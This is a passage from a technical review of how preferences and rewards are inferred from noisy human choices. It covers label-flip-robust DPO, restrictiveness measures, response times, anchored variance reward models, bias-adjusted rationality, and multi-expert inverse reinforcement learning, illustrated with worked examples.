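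Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how reliably one can tell from a single annotation whether its label was reversed. Even someone who knew the true reward, and thought the label equally likely to be faithful or reversed, would guess wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the true reward gap. For a gap of 2 points, that is 12%. To identify every reversed label among n comparisons, the gaps have to grow roughly in line with log n, which is about 10 for 20,000 comparisons.

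They also prove that the method can recover the relative sizes of the reward weights, even if a fixed share of the labels is reversed. The proof covers a fixed number of rounds of updating and makes strong assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- Each label is either faithful to the annotator's true choice or reversed.
- The reward gaps grow fast enough with the amount of data.
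- The initial fit already points in almost the right direction.

The last assumption can fail even when most labels are faithful. Luo and colleagues note that if label reversals depend on a feature, a minority of reversed labels can pull the initial fit in the wrong direction, and the method then stays near that fit.

A feature missing from the reward could have much the same effect. The tenant who wants low rent and sunlight picks the more expensive flat in 26% of pairs, and about 97% of those choices are for a sunny flat. An analyst who records only rent would see them as errors. If the analyst reversed them all, the corrected data would show a tenant who always takes the cheaper flat. The pattern in the supposed errors is also the best clue to the missing feature, so it is worth checking what the down-weighted comparisons have in common before discarding them.

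Luo and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 10 to 40% of labels reversed. When the reversals depended on a feature, the relative error in the reward weights was 0.526, compared with 0.666 for ordinary DPO. Most of the improvement was in the overall scale of the weights, which matters less than their direction. The angle between the inferred and true weights fell only from 0.591 to 0.566, whereas fitting the correct labels gave 0.153. When the reversals were random, the overall error again improved greatly, but the angle barely improved.

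The method did much better when only 5 or 10% of the labels were reversed, all of them in clear-cut comparisons. It flagged 95% of the reversals, and 91% of its flags were correct. The angle fell from 0.150 to 0.092, close to the 0.078 with the correct labels.

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, reversing 10 to 30% of the labels at random. They used a separate reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. As the share of reversed labels rose, ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, while the penalized method's stayed between 53% and 56%. An existing method that corrects labels by a fixed formula did about as well, averaging 54.0% against the penalized method's 54.1%.

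These are good results for robustness to random mistakes, although the consistency proof doesn't cover the settings used for the language model. The method caught only about 30% of the reversed labels and wrongly flagged 11 to 13% of the others. Because the reversals were random, the experiment also doesn't test the method on disagreements that depend on a feature missing from the reward.

### Measuring what a constraint rules out

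Before relying on a constraint, an analyst would like to know how much behaviour it excludes. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this by fitting a model to random, made-up behaviour. If it fits almost anything, a good fit to real people is not very informative. They define restrictiveness as

r = E_f [ min_θ d(f_θ, f) / d(f_naive, f) ]

Here f is a randomly drawn pattern of behaviour, f_θ is the model's prediction with parameters θ, and d measures distance. The naive prediction f_naive is a simple special case of the model. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model can fit every pattern, and 1 means it never does better than the naive prediction. The model's completeness is one minus the same ratio, computed on real behaviour.

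Fudenberg and colleagues apply this to prospect theory, a model of risky choice in which people distort probabilities and value extra money less and less. The data are certainty equivalents for 25 lotteries, the sure amounts that people consider as good as each lottery. With three parameters, prospect theory is 95% complete, measured against a baseline that predicts each lottery's average payout. But its restrictiveness is only 0.29, because it achieves an average completeness of 71% even on random data constrained by little more than a preference for better lotteries.

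Removing the parameter for the value of money lowers completeness only to 91% and raises restrictiveness to 0.49. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the two parameters for distorting probabilities are the more useful part of the theory. Counting parameters would not reveal this, because models with the same number can differ greatly in what they exclude.

The measure considers only the best-fitting parameters, but a theory usually comes with some idea of which values are plausible. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) therefore draws parameters from a distribution based on earlier studies and scores the resulting predictions without any fitting. The data are the responses of 179 people to 25 lotteries, and the baseline is the midpoint between each lottery's two prizes. Einsiedler also tests expected utility, which leaves probabilities undistorted,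 and disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes.

| Theory | Completeness when fitted | Completeness with parameters from earlier studies | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.972 | 0.641 | 66% |
| Expected utility | 0.616 | 0.521 | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.626 | 0.020 | 3% |

Disappointment aversion and expected utility predict about equally well when fitted. Without fitting, expected utility keeps most of its accuracy, but disappointment aversion does barely better than the midpoint.

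Most of prospect theory's restrictiveness comes from its parameter values, not its formula. On Einsiedler's version of restrictiveness, the formula scores 0.140 alone and 0.956 with parameters from earlier studies. This suggests that analysts who need a flexible rationality model might constrain it most effectively by deciding in advance which values of β are plausible.

These scores also depend on how much the earlier estimates vary. Einsiedler averages the errors of individual draws, so a theory scores lower when its parameters are uncertain, even if its average prediction is good. With parameters drawn uniformly from the allowed range, prospect theory scores −0.495, although the average of its predictions scores 0.811. The test data also come from one of the studies behind the theory's parameter values, but that is one study of 166.

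Both measures could be extended to a pair of reward and rationality model, which neither paper does. The analyst would hold the reward fixed, draw random choice probabilities, and measure how well the rationality model can make that reward fit them. For the traveller's morning and evening trips, with coin flips as the naive prediction and KL divergence as the distance, the results are:

| Reward | Rationality model | Restrictiveness | Completeness on her trips |
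|---|---|---|---|
| Time and lighting | One β, zero or more | 0.75 | 100% |
| Time only | One β, zero or more | 0.76 | 74% |
| Time only | Separate βs, zero or more | 0.50 | 100% |
| Time only | Separate βs of either sign | 0 | 100% |

The time-only reward can match the true reward's fit only with a less restrictive rationality model. If the two βs can have either sign, a perfect fit is no evidence for the reward, because any behaviour would fit. Higher restrictiveness still doesn't prove that a reward and rationality model are correct. Her brother's choices would produce the same table, but the third row is correct for him.

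Random choice probabilities may also be a poor guide to absorption, since real missing features don't change behaviour at random. The analyst could instead simulate people whose rewards contain an extra, unrecorded term. Suppose this term is equally likely to add anything from −4 to 4 points to the park's value in the evening. A model with separate βs, each zero or more, would absorb the term completely 75% of the time, failing only when the term made the streets the better route.

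Under Einsiedler's approach, the analyst would choose plausible values of β before seeing the traveller's choices. If earlier studies suggested a β of 1 on both trips, the time-only reward would be 39% complete without fitting β, while the true reward would stay at 100%. But those studies would have had to estimate β too, and if they also left out lighting, they would have found low values in the evening. The analyst would then build their reward error into her rationality model.

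## Evidence from outside the choices

Analysts can also use data other than choices, which can help because such data depend on noise and value differently than choices do. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so analysts need a separate assumption about how each kind of data relates to what people want.

### How long people take to choose

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from much the same impossibility as Haile and colleagues, that analysts cannot infer preferences from choices alone without restricting the noise. The paper's authors say specialists have long known this and that it affects real research. In a 2000 study they cite, the data favoured theories of risk more complicated than expected utility when every choice was assumed to be equally noisy, but gave no reason to abandon expected utility once the noise could vary.

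Their solution relies on a finding from many psychology experiments that people decide faster when the options differ more. In their model, the difference a person perceives on a given occasion is the average difference in value plus that occasion's noise. The sign of this perceived difference determines what she chooses, and its size determines how long she takes. The analyst only has to assume that larger perceived differences lead to shorter decision times.

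Suppose a person takes option x with probability p and option y otherwise. Let F_x(t) be the share of her x choices that she makes within t seconds, and F_y(t) the same for y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if

F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)]·F_x(t) for every t

then x is worth at least as much to her as y on average, whatever the noise looks like. In other words, whenever the analyst stops the clock, x must have at least as many choices as y.

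The traveller's late-night trips illustrate the condition. Under the error distribution that earlier reconciled these trips with the time-only reward, the traveller perceives the streets as 1 point better on most nights and the park as about 10 points better on the rest. Suppose a decision takes 4 seconds divided by the perceived difference in points.

| Choices out of 100 late-night trips | Within 1 second | Within 2 seconds | Within 5 seconds | Eventually |
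|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets, true reward | 5 | 27 | 55 | 73 |
| Park, true reward | 1 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Streets, time-only reward | 0 | 0 | 73 | 73 |
| Park, time-only reward | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

Under the true reward, the streets are ahead at every point, so the condition holds and no error distribution can make a reward that favours the park fit the data. The time-only explanation predicts that she makes every park choice in under half a second, before she has chosen the streets at all.

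Models with symmetric noise, including Boltzmann choice, always produce data that satisfy the condition for the better option. The same is true of the standard drift-diffusion models from psychology, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. An analyst who believes one of these models can therefore use the condition instead without losing any information about the order of the observed options.

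Assuming symmetric noise can be a mistake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a 5% chance of winning 20, whose appetite for risk changes from one occasion to the next. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, even though the lottery is worth slightly more to her on average. It is worth far more than the sure payment when she feels bold and only somewhat less when she feels cautious. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that she prefers the sure payment. An analyst who used response times instead would see that half of her lottery choices were faster than any choice of the sure payment, so the condition for inferring a preference would fail and the analyst would draw no conclusion.

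This example depends on how we measure value across her moods. It gives the sure payment a value of 1 in every mood. If winning 20 had the same value in every mood instead, identical choices would imply that the sure payment is better on average. Response times can provide evidence for one of these scales over the other, but only if the scale that determines how fast she responds is also the one that matters to her.

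### Timing the two siblings

On the traveller's evening trips, the condition shows only that she prefers the park, which the time-only reward also implies. To find the error there, the analyst has to compare the sizes of differences in value, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show how to do this when noise is symmetric. If a person chooses an option with probability p above one half, the analyst finds the response time within which she makes a share (1 − p)/p of those choices. This time depends on the average difference in value, not on the spread of the noise.

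With the same rule for speed as before, the times are:

| | Takes the park | Time on morning trips | Time on evening trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller, who dislikes the dark | 88% and 62% | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Her brother, who is careless in the evening | 88% and 62% | 1 second | 1 second |

The siblings make the same choices but can be told apart by their response times. The time-only reward predicts equal response times in the morning and the evening, which is true of the brother but not the sister.

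The brother's noise makes him faster, since large errors make the options look further apart. But tiredness might also slow his decisions. If it made him four times slower at any given difference, his evening decision times would match his sister's exactly. The analyst therefore has to assume that the link between value and speed is the same in the morning and the evening, which is itself an exclusion restriction. The same problem arises in the games where Zhu and colleagues found both high noise and slow choices, since hard games may take longer to think about.

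If the noise has the same distribution in every choice, response times can predict exact choice rates for new pairs. The traveller makes 80% of her evening park choices within 8 seconds, and she takes the park within 8 seconds on 82% of all mornings. The method therefore predicts that she would choose a lit park over an equally quick dark one 82% of the time. This is correct because darkness lowers a park's value to her by 1.5 points. The assumption fails for her brother, whose noise differs between morning and evening.

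*Time Will Tell* also applies these tools to data and reports "remarkable prediction accuracy". Predicting choices between pairs that people haven't faced before is a harder test than predicting more of the same choices. But it still tests only choices, and the speed of a choice can mislead when the choice is biased. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that impulses are a complication. Someone who would rather eat at the vegetarian cafe may grab a donut very quickly on impulse, and the method would infer a strong preference for donuts.

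### Rating each option separately

Comparisons show which of two answers people prefer, but not whether either is any good. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use this missing information to separate value from noise. In their model, the value that annotators place on a response follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and a neural network predicts both. People prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

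Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s has the same effect as a low β.

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't determine each response's mean r and standard deviation s. Adding a constant to every mean changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Neither change affects how responses are ranked. The problem can be worse in practice when each prompt has only two responses, because the data then provide one preference rate for four unknown numbers, and only the network's tendency to produce similar outputs for similar texts narrows the possible values.

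Their solution is to collect two more labels for individual responses, which they call anchors. The labels record whether a response's value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If the shares of positive labels are q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal distribution, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, suppose annotators split 64–36 on two different pairs of responses, and the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 2 for "good".

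| | Acceptable | Good | Mean r | Standard deviation s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, preferred response | 99% | 4% | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| First pair, other response | 96% | 1% | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Second pair, preferred response | 77% | 40% | 1.5 | 2 |
| Second pair, other response | 60% | 23% | 0.5 | 2 |

Almost everyone finds both responses in the first pair acceptable but not good, so the split reflects a small difference in value. Opinions of the second pair vary widely, and the difference in means is four times as large. A single threshold couldn't distinguish the two pairs. If a response is labeled acceptable 77% of the time, its mean is 0.75 standard deviations above the threshold, but the standard deviation could be any size.

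Anchors also remove the flat direction in the loss that arose when the analyst fitted the traveller's β and her penalty for the dark together. Fang and colleagues prove that with two anchors the loss curves upwards in every direction. The curvature is weak if the thresholds are very close together or very extreme, because the labels then carry little information.

The estimates also provably converge to the true values, at a rate set by the smaller of the two datasets. The proof assumes that the true functions are smooth and that the anchors measure the same values as the comparisons. Convergence slows sharply as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs and a smoothness of 2 on the theorem's scale, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance for them.

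### Whose standard the anchors measure

Fang and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with 10,000 training examples, where the true means and standard deviations were known. Over 20 runs, the model with two anchors recovered these values better on average than the same model without anchors. It still did better when the researchers randomly corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels.

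They then trained reward models on four real datasets in which annotators often disagreed. Learning a variance without anchors gave about the same accuracy as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and the predicted means and standard deviations remained strongly correlated. With anchors, that correlation weakened and accuracy usually rose. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on one of the datasets, HelpSteer3, accuracy on RewardBench was 79.4% with Bradley–Terry, 78.7% with a learned variance but no anchors, and between 79.9% and 83.8% with anchors. On a second test, after training on the MultiPref dataset, one of the anchored models scored 58.2%, below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

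The researchers also trained a language model to maximize each learned reward and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Training on the reward from the variance model without anchors soon made the answers worse, while training on the rewards from the anchored models stayed stable.

But the anchors in these experiments came from models rather than people. Either another reward model supplied them, or language models scored responses on six qualities, including factual correctness and conciseness. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. The anchors therefore reflect the judging model's standards, whereas the proof requires labels that reflect the annotators' own values. Some of the improvement probably comes from copying a capable judge.

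This matters if annotators care about something the judge ignores, such as the warmth of an answer. The anchors then pull the mean towards the judge's opinion, and the model can account for some of the disagreement by raising the standard deviation, which would make the annotators' preference for warmth look like noise.

Annotators could provide the two labels themselves, which would remove this problem, but the analyst would still have to assume that people give ratings as carefully as they make choices. If the traveller's brother chose his route carelessly but filled in a questionnaire carefully, the anchors would underestimate the noise in his choices.

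### Letting a judge set β

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues use the formula given earlier to calculate β from D, a language model's estimate of the probability that an annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. On their larger dataset they set the steepness k to 30 and the threshold θ to 0.4, so β drops from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Because this drop is so steep, the language model's estimate mostly determines which choices count in practice.

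The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. The larger one, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases and 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired an unbiased answer with a biased one and simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and counted how often the language model gave the unbiased answer. The results for CogBias were:

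| Biased labels for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The language model scored 42.4% before any of this training. On BRU, with three biased labels for each unbiased one, using the judge's β gave 49.2% and using fixed values of β gave about 10%, though the test had only 21 questions.

The method can overrule a majority because β depends on the answer as well as the question. With three biased labels for each unbiased one, the unbiased answer gets the higher reward whenever its β is more than three times the β of the biased answer. With β values of 0.95 and 0.05, its reward is about 2.5 points higher. If β depended only on the question, both kinds of label would get the same β and the majority would win. When Horter and colleagues removed the information about which answer the annotator chose,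 the method scored 9.4% on BRU, no better than with a fixed β.

The researchers needed known correct answers to choose k and θ. On CogBias, they also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types that the judge consistently scored backwards, and reversed its scores for those types. The known answers serve much the same purpose here as the known rewards that Shah and colleagues used to train a planner.

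Success depended heavily on how often the judge recognized the bias. On CogBias, the unbiased answer rate rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge recognized at least 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognized less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues point out that poor judging didn't make these four cases worse, but the models trained with a fixed β were already wrong about 98% of the time, so they had little room to get worse.

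### When the judge mistakes a value for a bias

Suppose annotators read about a woman who is restoring her late father's boat, even though finishing the work would cost more than buying a similar one. Three-quarters of them say she should carry on, because they care about completing what a parent began. The judge flags their answers as the sunk-cost fallacy, one of the eight biases in BRU, because she has already spent money on the boat.

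With the βs above, the learned reward would favour buying another boat by about 2.5 points. The judge's β makes the reward predict the annotators' choices worse, so this isn't absorption as defined earlier. An analyst who trusted the annotators might take the poor fit as a warning, but one who uses this method already expects them to be wrong, so she may take it as confirmation that they are biased.

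Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for errors of logic, such as judging that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. It is weaker for sunk costs, because whether someone who considers them is making a mistake depends on what that person wants.

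They also added random noise to the judge's scores. By their measure, the βs still helped more than they hurt when the noise lowered the judge's accuracy from 83% to 57%. But a judge that misunderstands a value will make the same mistake every time, which random noise doesn't simulate. One could test for this with questions on which thoughtful people hold unusual values and can explain them, and count how often the judge calls their answers biased.

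### The same values in different surroundings

Watching people with the same reward in different environments can also narrow down the reward. In the earlier bridge example, a change to the reward made no difference to a cyclist with a discount factor of 0.99 but would lead one with a discount factor of 0.98 to cross more often. Observing both cyclists would therefore rule the change out.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when two people are enough. For one person, the reward depends on the choice probabilities and an unknown value v(s) for each state. Two people with the same reward must satisfy

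(1/β)·log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁·E₁[v₁(s′)] = (1/β)·log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂·E₂[v₂(s′)]

for every state and action. With ten junctions and three turnings at each, this gives 30 equations for 20 unknown values. Adding the same amount to every reward never affects choices, so the equations can determine at most 19 of the unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identified up to such a constant exactly when they determine all 19. An analyst can check this by computing the rank of a matrix built from the two environments. Two cities with the same layout and equally patient cyclists would fail the test. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also change the rank, so the researchers give a separate condition for approximate ones.

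Some parts of a reward remain hidden however many people the analyst observes. A cyclist who loves sunshine and one who doesn't care about it may ride identically, because neither can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that a variable people can't influence always prevents full identification of the reward. The traveller's dislike of darkness itself is hidden in the same way, but the analyst can detect her dislike of a dark park, because she can take the streets instead. The hidden part matters only if somebody gains control over the variable, for example by choosing when she travels.

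The theorem assumes that the noise level β is known and the same for everyone. If β is unknown but shared, only the scale of the reward is lost. If β varies between junctions, what can be recovered depends on whether it varies in the same way for both cyclists. Comparing the number of independent log-odds with the number of unknowns gives an upper limit on how much the data could determine.

| Assumption about noise | Log-odds from two cyclists | Unknown numbers | Constraints left over |
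|---|---|---|---|
| One known β | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| An unknown β for each junction, the same for both cyclists | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| An unknown β for each junction and each cyclist | 40 | 48 | None |

Constraints left over after fitting the reward can reveal that it is wrong. Suppose two cyclists ride in different cities, one with much better streetlights, and the analyst's states omit lighting. If β is known, usually no single reward will fit both cyclists' choices, so the analyst can tell that the model is wrong. But if β can vary by junction and cyclist, the model may treat the effect of lighting as noise in their choices.

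A third city would add 20 log-odds and 10 βs, bringing the totals to 60 log-odds and 58 unknowns, so identification becomes possible again. If each junction had only two turnings, each new city would add 10 log-odds and 10 βs, and the choices would identify only the order of the options, however many cities were added.

A contradiction could also mean that the two cyclists want different things. Observing one person before and after she moves would make this explanation less likely, although her habits and values might change with the move. Restricting the reward to a few features makes identification easier, as Rolland and colleagues show, but only if those features include everything that matters to her.

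### Asking about neglected features

A robot can also ask about whatever its demonstrations left unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on *Robots That Know What to Ask*, but its robot shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better, instead of requesting new demonstrations.

It first sorts its candidate features into those it learned well from the demonstrations, those the person neglected, and those a language model labels irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the neglected features, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Then it picks the question it expects to be most informative. It can also tell the person which neglected feature to focus on, in which case it sets β to zero for every other feature.

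In simulations with a robot arm, the revised starting beliefs improved the reward by an average of 13.0% over a standard method after five questions and 11.3% after ten. Telling simulated people to focus on one feature helped at first but could hurt later, because their answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others.

Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 participants each answered ten questions per task about how a robot should carry coffee. The revised beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more than their separate effects would suggest. Participants were told which four goals to pursue, and the robot had information about which feature was unclear, so the study is good evidence that the questions work once the diagnosis is right.

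The method can correct a model that mistakes neglect of a known feature for indifference, but it can't discover a feature missing from the candidate list. A robot with no measure of distance to the person's body will never ask about that distance. Telling people to concentrate on the laptop may hide the omission, because those who comply will stop showing that they care about anything else. The language model's list of irrelevant features carries the same risk as a judge of bias, since a feature that matters only to someone with unusual preferences may look irrelevant.

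Different questions would be much better at finding missing features. Suppose the analyst who records only rent shows each tenant two flats with the same rent, one sunny and one dark. The recorded difference is zero, so the model predicts an even split for every value of β. The tenant who likes sunlight picks the sunny flat 88% of the time, and about a dozen such pairs would probably reveal the error. The careless tenant who cares only about rent picks it half the time. The analyst doesn't have to suspect sunlight in advance if she shows tenants the flats or detailed photographs in random order and looks for what the chosen flats have in common.

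Merker and colleagues note that when two options agree on all the features that enter the model of the person's answer, that answer provides no information about the reward weights. A robot that chooses questions by expected information would therefore never ask the person to compare two such options, so the analyst has to set aside some questions for testing the list of features.
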